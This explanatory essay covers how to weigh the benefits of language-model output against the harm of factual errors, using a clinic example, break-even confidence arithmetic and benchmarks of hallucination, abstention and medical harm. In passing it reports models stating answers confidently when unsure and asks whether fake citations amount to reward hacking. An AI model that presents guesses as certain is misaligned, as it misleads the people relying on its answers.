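# Weighing benefit and harm when a language model's output may be factually wrong

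## What has to be weighed when a model's answer may be wrong?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written request. People use these models to draft letters, summarise documents, write software and answer questions. Much of the text is accurate and useful, but some is false. The false parts are usually as well written as the rest, so a reader may act on them before anyone notices. Anyone deciding whether to use the text has to weigh its benefits against the harm its errors could cause, without knowing which parts are wrong.

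### How a model produces text

Developers train a model on a very large amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. To answer a request, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text so far and repeats this until the answer is complete. No step in this basic procedure checks a finished sentence against the facts. Some products add a web search, which gives the model documents to draw on, but the model still composes its sentences in the same way.

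Dilek Hakkani-Tür, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, compared models to a very advanced autocomplete in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* (April 2024). Their output may well be accurate where the training text covers a subject well, but they produce answers even where it doesn't. Amr Awadallah, who runs the AI company Vectara, said in the same article that models also err because developers train them on far more text than they can store. The models keep something like a compressed copy and fill in the gaps. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) says that models guess when they lack the answer. Newer models sometimes decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, though some decline far more often than others.

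A model's guesses follow the same patterns as its correct answers, so they are hard to spot. The consultant Cook, in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, calls the output "plausible by construction". He writes that a model that gets the capital of Illinois wrong might answer Chicago but would not answer Seattle. A reader who does not already know that the capital is Springfield would see nothing odd about Chicago.

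In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to summarise a paper he had published in 2018. The summary reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change from workshops in Manchester and Bristol, and it neither dealt with memory nor contained the 27% figure. Illingworth caught the error only because he had written the paper, and he thought the precise percentage made the claim seem as if it had been checked.

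A model's tone is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which its Claude Opus 5 model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) argues that people take fluent language as a sign of meaning and intent, and so assume that text imitating an expert has an expert's knowledge behind it.

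Researchers disagree about how much theory can explain about models' errors. Three computer scientists at the National University of Singapore published a proof in 2024 that no language model can learn every computable function, so every model must fail on some solvable problems. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Scientific American that the argument seemed accurate but too broad to explain particular errors, since models also go wrong on simple requests. The disagreement makes little practical difference to someone using a model today, because some of the output will be wrong either way.

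### From output to consequence

Suppose a patient with rheumatoid arthritis writes to her clinic to ask how often she should take her methotrexate tablets, and mentions that she has had a sore throat and a fever since the weekend. The clinic uses a language model to draft its replies, and the model produces a clear, friendly draft with an instruction to take the tablets once a day. But patients take methotrexate for arthritis once a week, and taking the weekly dose every day can poison them.

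The model's draft is a *wrong output*, meaning text that states something false or leaves out something the task required, and it does both. "Once a day" is a *hallucination*, a false statement presented as fact. It is also an *error of commission*, which means stating or recommending something that should not be there. The draft also contains an *error of omission*, which means leaving out something that should be there. A fever in someone on methotrexate can be a sign of a dangerous fall in white blood cells, so the draft should have told her to ring the clinic at once, but it didn't. Omissions are awkward to check for, because a nurse could correct every false statement in the draft and still send a reply that never mentions the fever. The draft has already brought some benefit, since it took seconds to produce and a nurse would have needed several minutes.

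**Someone may review the output.** The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer detects and corrects before use. A *missed error* is a wrong output that gets past the reviewer and is used. A *false rejection* is a correct output that the reviewer discards or ignores, which wastes the time the draft had saved. Reviewing also takes the nurse's time, and a wrong dose is easy to miss in a courteous, well-organised message.

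*Harm* is the damage that follows when someone acts, or fails to act, because of a wrong output. A patient who is wrongly told to take her tablets daily may do so, or she may notice that the label on the box disagrees and phone the pharmacy. It is also harm if she stays at home with a fever because the reply did not mention fever. A correct reply likewise does most of its good when someone acts on it, as when the patient takes the right dose.

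The result of a model's answer has to be compared with a *baseline*, which is what would have happened without the model, including the errors people make unaided. If the model wrongly wrote "daily", a tired nurse might have typed the same thing, or the patient might have waited three days for any answer. Norman and colleagues point out that for people with little access to a clinic, a language model may be the only option.

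Invented figures make the chain easier to follow. Of 1,000 drafts, 20 give a wrong dose. The nurses catch 15 of these, a catch rate of 75%, and miss five. Two of the five patients spot the conflict with the label and three take the wrong dose. In general:

expected harm per output = share of outputs that are wrong × (1 − catch rate) × chance that someone acts on a missed error × damage when they do

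Here the product of the first three terms is 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.003, or three patients in a thousand. If nurses writing on their own would have led four patients in a thousand to take a wrong dose, the model has made the clinic slightly safer, even though it was wrong 20 times. If they would have led only one to do so, using the model would have caused two more patients to take a wrong dose, and the clinic would have to decide whether the time saved and the quicker replies justified the added harm.

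Only the first term of the formula describes the model. The rest depend on where the text is used, so the same false sentence can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. "Take the tablets once a day" does no damage in an exercise where student nurses have to find the mistake. In a standard letter to every methotrexate patient, it could injure dozens of people. Norman and colleagues give the example of voters who ask when early voting starts. Models have given wrong dates and, when users asked how to get to the date from an official website, described a path through pages that do not exist. A wrong date matters little in a pupil's essay on elections, but a voter who relies on it may miss the chance to vote early. Invented court cases would be fine in a novel, but Scientific American reports that a federal judge fined a New York law firm $5,000 for putting more than six of them into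 a brief in a personal injury case.

### How often current models are wrong

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, tests models on a large set of factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The leading model in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9% or so.

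Other figures from 2026 look much worse. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports that a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in one test were "highly problematic". *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that major AI models failed to answer financial questions correctly 57% of the time.

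The studies measure error differently, so their figures don't show that models are nearly five times as unreliable about money as about facts in general. "Failed to answer correctly" can include refusals and incomplete answers, and counting those would make Fable 5.2's figure 21% rather than 12%. "Highly problematic" is a judgement of severity, so it presumably excludes milder errors. The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini also change, so a figure for either product soon becomes outdated.

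The choice of questions matters at least as much. When Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of its test in October 2026, it removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. OpenAI went further in choosing hard cases for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testing the model on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent ordinary use, where it expects errors to be much rarer.

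A model's error rate depends on what is counted. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from August 2025, reports that 12.9% of the older GPT-4o model's individual claims were incorrect and that, in the same conversations, 20.6% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. Either number could be called "the error rate". The average response had 6.8 correct claims, so the claim-level figure implies roughly one wrong claim per response, many of them evidently minor. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of hallucination either. The one that Norman and colleagues propose includes statements that an expert judges unverified, so a test based on it would record more hallucinations than a test that counted only false statements.

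Abstention causes the most confusion. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Most scoreboards rank by accuracy, which rewards guessing.

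Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" to measure this habit, but it is easy to misread. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so it does not show how many questions a model got right. For Fable 5.2 it is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. It matches the financial figure only by coincidence, since the two numbers measure different things. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%, which means that when it did not answer correctly, it nearly always declined or gave a partial answer.

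A model can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on the other. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the test than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 18 wrong, for a net score of 32 and a hallucination rate of 36%. If it then attempts more questions and gets 60 right and 20 wrong, its net score rises to 40 and its hallucination rate to 50%, with only two more wrong answers. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers, which left its net score about the same. Whether the extra correct answers justify the extra wrong ones depends on how much a wrong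 answer harms the person who receives it.

The clinic in the example needs to know what share of its own drafts are wrong, and none of these tests measures that. Anthropic, for instance, ran the questions without web search, while a drafting tool may have access to the patient's record. Norman and colleagues argue for tests set in the field where people will use the model, with experts involved from the start. They say they learned the need for this through difficult experience while building a set of 64 medical and political questions.

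### The cost of an error and the cost of checking

Even a reliable error rate would not settle whether to use a model for a task. Cook proposes considering how much harm an error would do if it went unnoticed and how much work it takes to check whether the output is right. Each can be high or low, which gives four combinations.

| | Checking is cheap | Checking is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **An error costs little** | A decorative image | A ten-hour audiobook read by a synthetic voice |
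| **An error costs a lot** | The dose in a reply to a patient | Safety-critical software generated by someone who cannot program |

Images are Cook's ideal case, because an image that looks all right is all right. He considers synthetic speech fairly easy to check, since listening takes little effort, though he allows that checking may take too much effort in some settings. A long audiobook seems to be one such setting, because somebody has to listen for ten hours to find a few mispronounced names. Cook mentions an AI-narrated book whose producer had left such errors in.

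The dose is easy to check because the nurse can compare it with the prescription in a few seconds, though she may not think to do so. A fault in the software would have serious consequences, and the user has no practical way to find it, which is the combination Cook warns against.

A task's place in the table depends on who is doing it and why. An experienced programmer who asks for code he could have written himself should find the errors fairly easily, so the same request belongs further left for him. Illingworth could reject the 27% at a glance, but anyone else would have had to go to the original paper. He estimates that his routine check, asking for the source, takes about two minutes.

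When errors are harmful and hard to catch, Cook suggests either reducing the harm or making the output easier to check. The clinic could do some of each. Its software could copy the dose from the prescription record and have the model write only the surrounding sentences, so the model couldn't get the dose wrong. The screen could also show the patient's original message beside the draft, giving the nurse a better chance of noticing the fever.

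## How confident must one be before acting on an unchecked answer?

Suppose the clinic in the earlier example sends the model's replies to patients without a nurse reading them first. The clinic cannot tell which replies are wrong, but it can work out the *break-even confidence*, the probability of being right above which sending a reply does more good than harm. This depends on how much a right answer helps the people involved and how much a wrong one harms them, so two organisations using the same model can need very different levels of confidence.

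### The break-even rule

The calculation uses three values. B is the benefit of a right answer, H is the harm from a wrong one, and V is the value of not using the answer. All three must use the same unit, such as pounds or minutes of a nurse's time, and each is an average. If a wrong dose does 1,000 units of damage when a patient follows it, and half of patients do, then H is 500.

If p is the probability that the answer is right, using it is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average. That is at least as good as not using it when

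pB − (1 − p)H ≥ V

Adding H to both sides gives p(B + H) ≥ H + V, so the clinic should use the answer when

p ≥ (H + V) / (B + H)

With B = 10, H = 500 and V = 0, the break-even confidence is 500/510, or about 98%. One wrong answer cancels the benefit of 50 right ones, so the clinic needs at least 50 right answers for every wrong one. Other values of H, with B still at 10 and V at 0, give these results:

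| Harm of a wrong answer | Break-even confidence | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 90 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 500 | 98% | 1 in 51 |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 1 in 501 |

Error rates are easier to work with because the high percentages are so close together. Going from 98% to 99.8% is a rise of less than two percentage points, but it means making a tenth as many errors.

Setting V to zero assumes that a patient who gets no reply is neither better nor worse off. If a patient with a fever would otherwise wait three days, V might be −100, and the break-even confidence falls to 400/510, or 78%. If a nurse would write the reply instead, V is usually positive. Say she is right 99% of the time, her right and wrong answers have the same values as the model's, and her time is worth 3 units. Then V is 9.9 − 5 − 3 = 1.9, and the model has to be right 98.4% of the time. Counting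 the nurse's time lowers this threshold by only 0.6 percentage points, because 3 units is small compared with a harm of 500.

The rule is much older than language models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits it to Chow's 1970 work on when a system should decline to decide a case.

### Why models answer when they are unsure

A model could apply the rule itself by abstaining when its confidence is too low. OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination, by Adam Kalai and three co-authors, offers an explanation of why models often guess instead.

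Part of the explanation lies in the first stage of training, when the model learns from a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it has little to go on if it has seldom seen the date. The paper's mathematics implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in the autumn, when his birthday falls.

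Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers compare their models on tests that usually discourage this. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none. In the break-even rule, H and V are both zero, so the required confidence is zero. A model that guessed a birthday at random would be right about one time in 365 and would still outscore a model that admitted it did not know. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

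Kalai and his co-authors propose stating a *confidence target*, t, in the question itself. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right one gains 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 at 75%, 9 at 90% and 49 at 98%. (The 2025 version of the paper gives 2 points for the 75% target, which does not fit its formula.)

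Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it is likely to do, but "Why Language Models Hallucinate" considers this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The paper argues that even an arbitrary confidence target is useful if the question states it. When the penalty is unstated, one model may score best if errors are penalized lightly and another if they are penalized heavily, but a model that can adjust to a stated target could score best at every target. The paper also recommends including targets in the main tests that developers compete on, since a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh dozens that reward guessing.

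*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises errors, which Claude Fable 5.2 now leads. The test's net score takes off one point for each wrong answer, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. With the clinic's ratio of 50 to 1, Fable 5.2's 79% right and 12% wrong would give 79 − 600 = −521, far below the zero that a model would get by declining every question. The test is deliberately hard, so Fable 5.2 would not necessarily do so badly on patients' messages, but a leading score on the test is no evidence that a model is accurate enough for the clinic.

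The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. According to Moon, the published version gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. The break-even point is the same, since answering earns p on average and abstaining earns t.

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the explanation that models give false answers because of how they are scored. They argue that the transformer, the kind of network behind these models, always has to produce a next word and cannot detect when it lacks the facts. Better scoring would then change how a model expresses itself but would not help it recognize when to abstain. They propose an outside program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and withholds any claim that fails. They report that this program stopped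 every false answer in their experiments.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The models were more likely to abstain on questions where their confidence had been low. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also altered the internal activity associated with confidence. The model abstained less when they raised confidence and more when they lowered it. Models therefore have an internal signal that affects whether they answer, though the signal may be wrong about a particular fact.

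It is still uncertain how much a better scoring method would help. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai's paper attributes errors to both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but has no experiment that separates the two.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The published version of Kalai's paper includes a trial of the proposal. Moon reports that the four leading models tested abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90% all four still gave so many wrong answers that they scored worse than a model that never answered.

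Moon then tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. With a target of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the target from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it reduced it by less than one percentage point with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it.

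Individual decisions were also sometimes inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a target of 50% has no good reason to answer it at 90%, but such reversals occurred on 13.5% of the questions on average, and on 40% for one version. In another experiment, Moon told the models how likely their answers were to be right, and the target still barely affected their decisions.

Larger models respond more to instructions about how confident to be before answering, but not reliably. Kumaran and colleagues found that the models they tested abstained more when told to use a higher confidence threshold. Moon notes that one of those models, GPT-4o, still abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. It should have answered all of them, because each question had four options and even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right.

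So if the clinic tells a model to abstain unless it is 98% sure, the model may well abstain more often, but the answers it still gives could be right much less than 98% of the time. The clinic would have to measure how often they are right.

### When some errors cost more than others

A test with a single confidence target treats every wrong answer as equally bad, although a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong film title. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer. Half the questions come from 17 existing datasets in fields such as medicine, law and programming. The other half have no proper answer because they contain a false premise or leave out necessary information, so the model should decline them or ask for clarification.

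A response has one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| A right answer | +1 |
| A wrong answer | −L, where L depends on the question |
| Declining a question that has no proper answer | +1 |
| Declining a question that the model could have answered | −C |

C is the cost of a needless refusal, which arises because the user still needs the information and has to get it from customer support or another system. Lei and colleagues set it at 2 for their main results. For a question that does have an answer, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average and declining is worth −C, so the model should answer when

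p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

This is the break-even rule with B = 1, H = L and V = −C. With C = 2, the threshold is 0 for L = 2, about 86% for L = 20 and about 98.5% for L = 200. It is 0 at L = 2 because a wrong answer then carries the same penalty as a needless refusal, so guessing is never worse than refusing.

The formula assumes that the question is certain to have an answer. If the model estimates a 50% chance that it has none, declining is worth −0.5 on average (half of −2 plus half of +1), and the threshold at L = 2 rises from 0 to 50%. Recognising unanswerable questions therefore matters a great deal on this benchmark.

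Lei and colleagues had language models estimate the harm done by wrong answers to these 15,000 questions, because nobody has records of it. They made 18,750 sets of four questions. For each set, a model picked the questions on which a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm, assuming that an ordinary adult relied on the answer. Two models judged each set, a third joined if they disagreed, and two more expensive models joined if there was still no majority. A statistical procedure then combined the choices into a single scale. The researchers set the middle value of L at 2, citing research in which people weighed losses of money about twice as heavily as equal gains. The values run from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.1, so the L = 200 example is well above the benchmark's range.

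To check the estimates, 25 postgraduate students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way. The correlation between their ranking and the models' was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is decent evidence for which errors are more harmful, but weaker evidence for how harmful they are. The scale reflects how consistently the judges rated one error as worse than another, and they could all agree even if the difference in harm was small. The thresholds also depend on the chosen middle value. Raising it from 2 to 10 would raise the threshold for the middle question from zero to 73%.

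Lei and colleagues tested 20 models and summarised each one's results in a *utility score*. They ranked each model's responses by confidence and calculated the average points as they kept more of the responses and replaced the rest with refusals. They rescaled the result so that 0 is the worst possible and 1 the best. For the main comparison, their only measure of confidence was whether the model had answered or declined. "Thinking" in the table is a setting that lets a model reason at length before replying.

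| Model | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 80% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 62% | 0.730 |
| MiMo V2.5, thinking off | 60% | 82% | 0.748 |
| MiMo V2.5, thinking on | 74% | 58% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, thinking off | 61% | 79% | 0.699 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, thinking on high | 77% | 63% | 0.732 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate of the 20 models on answerable questions but only fourteenth in utility. GPT-5, an older model, scored 0.005 higher in utility despite being 14 percentage points less accurate. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest utility with an accuracy of only 62%, largely because it declined 92% of the unanswerable questions and avoided more of the errors that reduce utility most. Turning thinking on made all four of the models tested this way more accurate, but also more likely to answer questions they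 should have declined. Luna's utility rose as a result, MiMo V2.5's fell, and that of the other two hardly changed.

These results depend heavily on the mix of questions. Few organisations receive as many unanswerable questions as answerable ones, and Sol would do better where most questions have an answer. The results also depend on C, the penalty for a refusal. The ranking stayed much the same for values of C between 0.5 and 4, but changed substantially from 16 upwards, where models that attempt more questions have an advantage. The benchmark supports the claim that accuracy alone is a poor guide more strongly than it supports choosing any particular model.

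Telling the models to consider the risk of each question before answering had mixed effects. It raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's utility score from 0.606 to 0.749, but Qwen3.7 Plus's score rose only from 0.663 to 0.666, although a simple hint about refusing had raised it to 0.768. Models seem to do better when they are given the costs. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested models on 324 scenarios in which they had to decide whether to rely on an unreliable partner, with the costs and rules spelled out. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of them. These tasks differ too much from UtilityBench for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that a capable model can do the arithmetic and has more difficulty choosing the inputs.

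### Where the rule can mislead

**A model's stated confidence may be wrong.** The rule needs the true probability that an answer is right, which can be far from the stated confidence. A model is *well calibrated* if the two match, so that answers it gives at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. When B is 10 and H is 500, even a small gap between them can turn a net benefit into a net harm. Answers that are right 99% of the time are worth 9.9 − 5 = 4.9 units each on average. If the stated confidence is 99% but only 95% of the answers are right, they are worth 9.5 − 25 = −15.5 units each, and the clinic does more harm than good by sending them.

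Training can make this problem worse. In all four model families that Moon studied, training models towards preferred responses increased their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, by an average of 9 percentage points, but barely changed their accuracy.

A developer can correct a model's confidence using questions with known answers, but the correction may not work on other questions. Moon had models judge whether their own answers were correct, converted these judgements into probabilities, and used a separate program to withhold answers whose probability fell below a target. When the conversion was based on the same kind of questions, the program released fewer answers as the target rose, from 46% at a target of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But when Moon based the conversion on one trivia collection and applied it to another, the program released 29% of answers at the 75% target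 and scored worse than if it had released none. With the two collections swapped, it was too cautious. A clinic that calibrates a model on exam questions could have the same trouble with real messages.

Checking calibration near 98% takes many examples. Even if a reviewer finds no errors, the clinic needs about 150 answers to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. If H were 5,000, it would need about 1,500.

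A good average can also hide a group of messages on which the model does badly. Suppose 95% of messages are routine and the model gets 99.5% of them right, while the other 5% are unusual and it gets only 70% right. Its overall accuracy is 98%, which is about the break-even point. But answers to unusual messages lose an average of 143 units each, which cancels all the gains from routine ones. The clinic would do much better to use the model only for routine messages, provided it can tell which ones are routine.

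**The worst harm may be rare.** H would be 500 if every wrong answer did 500 units of damage, or if one wrong answer in a thousand did 500,000 units and the rest did none. The break-even confidence is the same in both cases, but H is far harder to measure in the second. With an error rate of 2%, a disaster would occur about once in 50,000 answers. There would be roughly a 90% chance that a trial of 5,000 answers included no disaster, and the clinic might conclude that the model's errors were harmless.

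Some harm is also irreversible. In an expected-value calculation, enough saved minutes can outweigh a death, and many people would reject that trade. A clinic can set a separate limit on the chance of death or serious injury and apply the break-even rule only to uses that stay within it. The limit can't be zero, because that would rule out every way of answering patients, including having nurses do it, since nurses make fatal mistakes too.

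H also depends on how soon someone notices the error. Lei and colleagues list the possibility of correcting an error before it does harm among the things a benchmark cannot fully specify. A patient who takes methotrexate daily for two days before a pharmacist stops her is in much less danger than one who takes it daily for two weeks. A clinic that rarely follows up its patients can therefore need more confidence before acting on the same answer.

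**Thousands of people may get the same error.** A model might answer the same question for 10,000 patients, with a 99% chance of being right each time. If its errors are independent, about 100 patients get a wrong answer and the total gain is about 49,000 units. If every patient gets the same answer, there is a 99% chance of gaining 100,000 units and a 1% chance of losing 5 million. The average gain is 49,000 units in both cases, so the rule treats them the same, but a health service could have good reason to avoid the second.

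Shared errors can also do more damage than the same number of separate ones. If thousands of voters had the same wrong date for early voting, for instance, the result of an election could change. H then rises with the number of people misled, so an estimate based on a single user is too low. But once somebody finds a shared error, the deployer (the organisation that put the model to use) may be able to correct it for everyone at once.

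**The people who benefit may not be the people harmed.** The rule adds everyone's gains and losses together. Suppose that, of the 10 units of benefit from a right answer, the clinic gets 8 in saved time and the patient gets 2. Of the 500 units of harm from a wrong answer, the clinic bears 20 and the patient 480. A clinic that considered only its own gains and losses would break even at about 71% confidence, so it would accept a model that was wrong more than a quarter of the time. The patient's break-even confidence is 99.6%. If the model is right 98.5% of the time, the net benefit averages 2.35 units per answer, but the clinic gains 7.58 and the patient loses 5.23.

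## How harmful are wrong answers compared with the alternatives?

The break-even rule requires estimates of the harm from a wrong answer (H) and the value of not using the answer (V), and an error rate measures neither. Suppose one model makes ten small errors per hundred replies, such as suggesting a blood test a week too early, while another makes one error per hundred, recommending a tenfold overdose. The second model has a tenth of the error rate but is probably far more dangerous. Whether either is worth using also depends on what patients would get otherwise, which could be a specialist's opinion or nothing.

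Some of the best evidence on both questions is medical. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI systems on real medical consultations and had doctors rate how much harm each possible error could do. They also ran a randomised study of doctors working with and without AI. The team thoroughly revised the December 2025 version in July 2026 and included newer models. All NOHARM figures below come from the revision, so they differ from those in earlier accounts of the study.

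### How NOHARM measures harm

NOHARM stands for Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine. Its cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist, who replies without seeing the patient. The researchers selected 100 of 16,399 consultations, ten from each of ten specialties such as cardiology and neurology. They changed details to protect patients' privacy and sometimes added missing information, but kept much of the uncertainty and distraction of the original questions. Specialists then chose ten ways to alter each case without changing the right advice, such as adding to the patient's medical history. The resulting 1,000 variants test whether a model's advice stays the same.

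The researchers used eight language models to generate good and bad actions that a doctor might plausibly take in each case. Physicians merged the duplicates and checked the rest, which left 4,249 actions, about 42 per case. Three doctors rated each action independently, giving 12,747 ratings from a panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists.

The rating scale combines two judgements: whether an action's expected benefits outweigh its expected harm, and how severe the harm would be if a model got it wrong.

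| Rating | Judgement | What counts as an error | Severity of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Severe |
| 8 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Moderate |
| 7 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Mild |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | Neither | None |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Mild |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Moderate |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Severe |

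The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three experts agreed that it was. They moved errors on which the experts were divided down a level, so their figures for severe harm leave these out.

The overall score weights mild errors at 1, moderate errors at 8 and severe errors at 24. As an example with invented ratings, suppose the right advice for the patient with a fever who takes methotrexate is to get an urgent blood count (24), pause the methotrexate (8), and rest and drink fluids (1). One model recommends only rest and fluids. Another recommends all three, plus an unnecessary throat swab, which is a mild error (1).

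| | Short reply | Full reply |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate recommendations | 0 | 1 |
| Precision (weighted share of the advice given that was appropriate) | 1/1 = 100% | 33/34 = 97% |
| Recall (weighted share of the appropriate advice that the reply included) | 1/33 = 3% | 33/33 = 100% |
| Harmonic mean of the two, called F1 | 6% | 99% |

The short reply contains no false statements, so a test that counted only false statements would rank it first. NOHARM also gives zero to any response with a severe error, so the short reply's final score would be 0 rather than 6%.

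Wu and colleagues chose the weights because the ranking of models stayed stable when the weights were varied slightly. They had no evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one, so a clinic could not use 24 for H in its own calculation. The share of cases with a severe error is easier to interpret because it does not depend on the weights.

Language models also mark the responses, by matching each one to the list of rated actions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with doctors was 0.80, compared with 0.78 among the doctors themselves.

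### How the models compared with doing nothing

The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, which look up medical sources before answering. The best system made a potentially severe error in 2.9% of cases and the worst in 24.6%. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) identifies the best system as LiSA, the company's own clinical tool. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) gives the range for general-purpose models. The researchers also scored a hypothetical response that recommended no action.

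| Response | Share of cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| LiSA | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.5, the best general-purpose model | 8.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, the worst | about 24.5% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

Even the worst model could have caused severe harm in a third fewer cases than doing nothing. Across all the models, more than 80% of the severe errors were failures to recommend something vital. The models seldom recommended something dangerous.

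Doing nothing can only produce errors of omission, so the 37% means that in 37 of the 100 cases, all three raters thought that leaving out some action could cause severe harm. In the other 63, doing nothing carried no such risk, and a model could only add to it. If Llama 4 Maverick's errors split in the same way as the models' errors overall, it recommended something severely harmful in up to about 5% of cases. A model can be much safer than doing nothing on average and still endanger some patients who would have been fine without it.

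The marking may exaggerate the share of omissions. If a response implies an action without stating it, the marking program may record an omission. A response also loses points only for bad advice that is on the list, so a dangerous recommendation that nobody anticipated could go uncounted. With 42 actions per case, the list is probably broad enough that omissions would still be the majority, but their exact share is uncertain.

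All the models did worse on the altered cases, though the right advice had not changed. This matters for a clinic that tests a model on tidy examples, because its patients will describe the same problem in many ways. General ability was also a poor guide to safety. Among the stronger half of models on each of six other benchmarks, a higher score had almost no relation to the rate of severe errors.

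Combining models reduced harm in some arrangements. A second model could revise the first one's answer, or one model could merge the answers of several. The three best combinations all had GPT-5.5 produce the final answer. Combining models without regard to order or relative strength could make results worse.

In NOHARM, the clinical tools as a group beat the best general-purpose models. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that another 2026 study found the reverse. In that study, researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared three general models with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models may have had an advantage, since their training data includes medical exams and OpenAI created HealthBench, one of the tests. NOHARM guards against this by using a private set of cases, which is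 a reason to give its ranking more weight. But the two studies tested different models, and a hospital choosing between products would do better to try them on its own cases.

### When caution does harm

A model can harm a patient by saying nothing when the patient has nobody else to ask. This is why the prospect of a three-day wait lowered the clinic's break-even confidence from 98% to 78%. A model that always required 98% confidence would stay silent in many cases where an answer would have helped such a patient on average.

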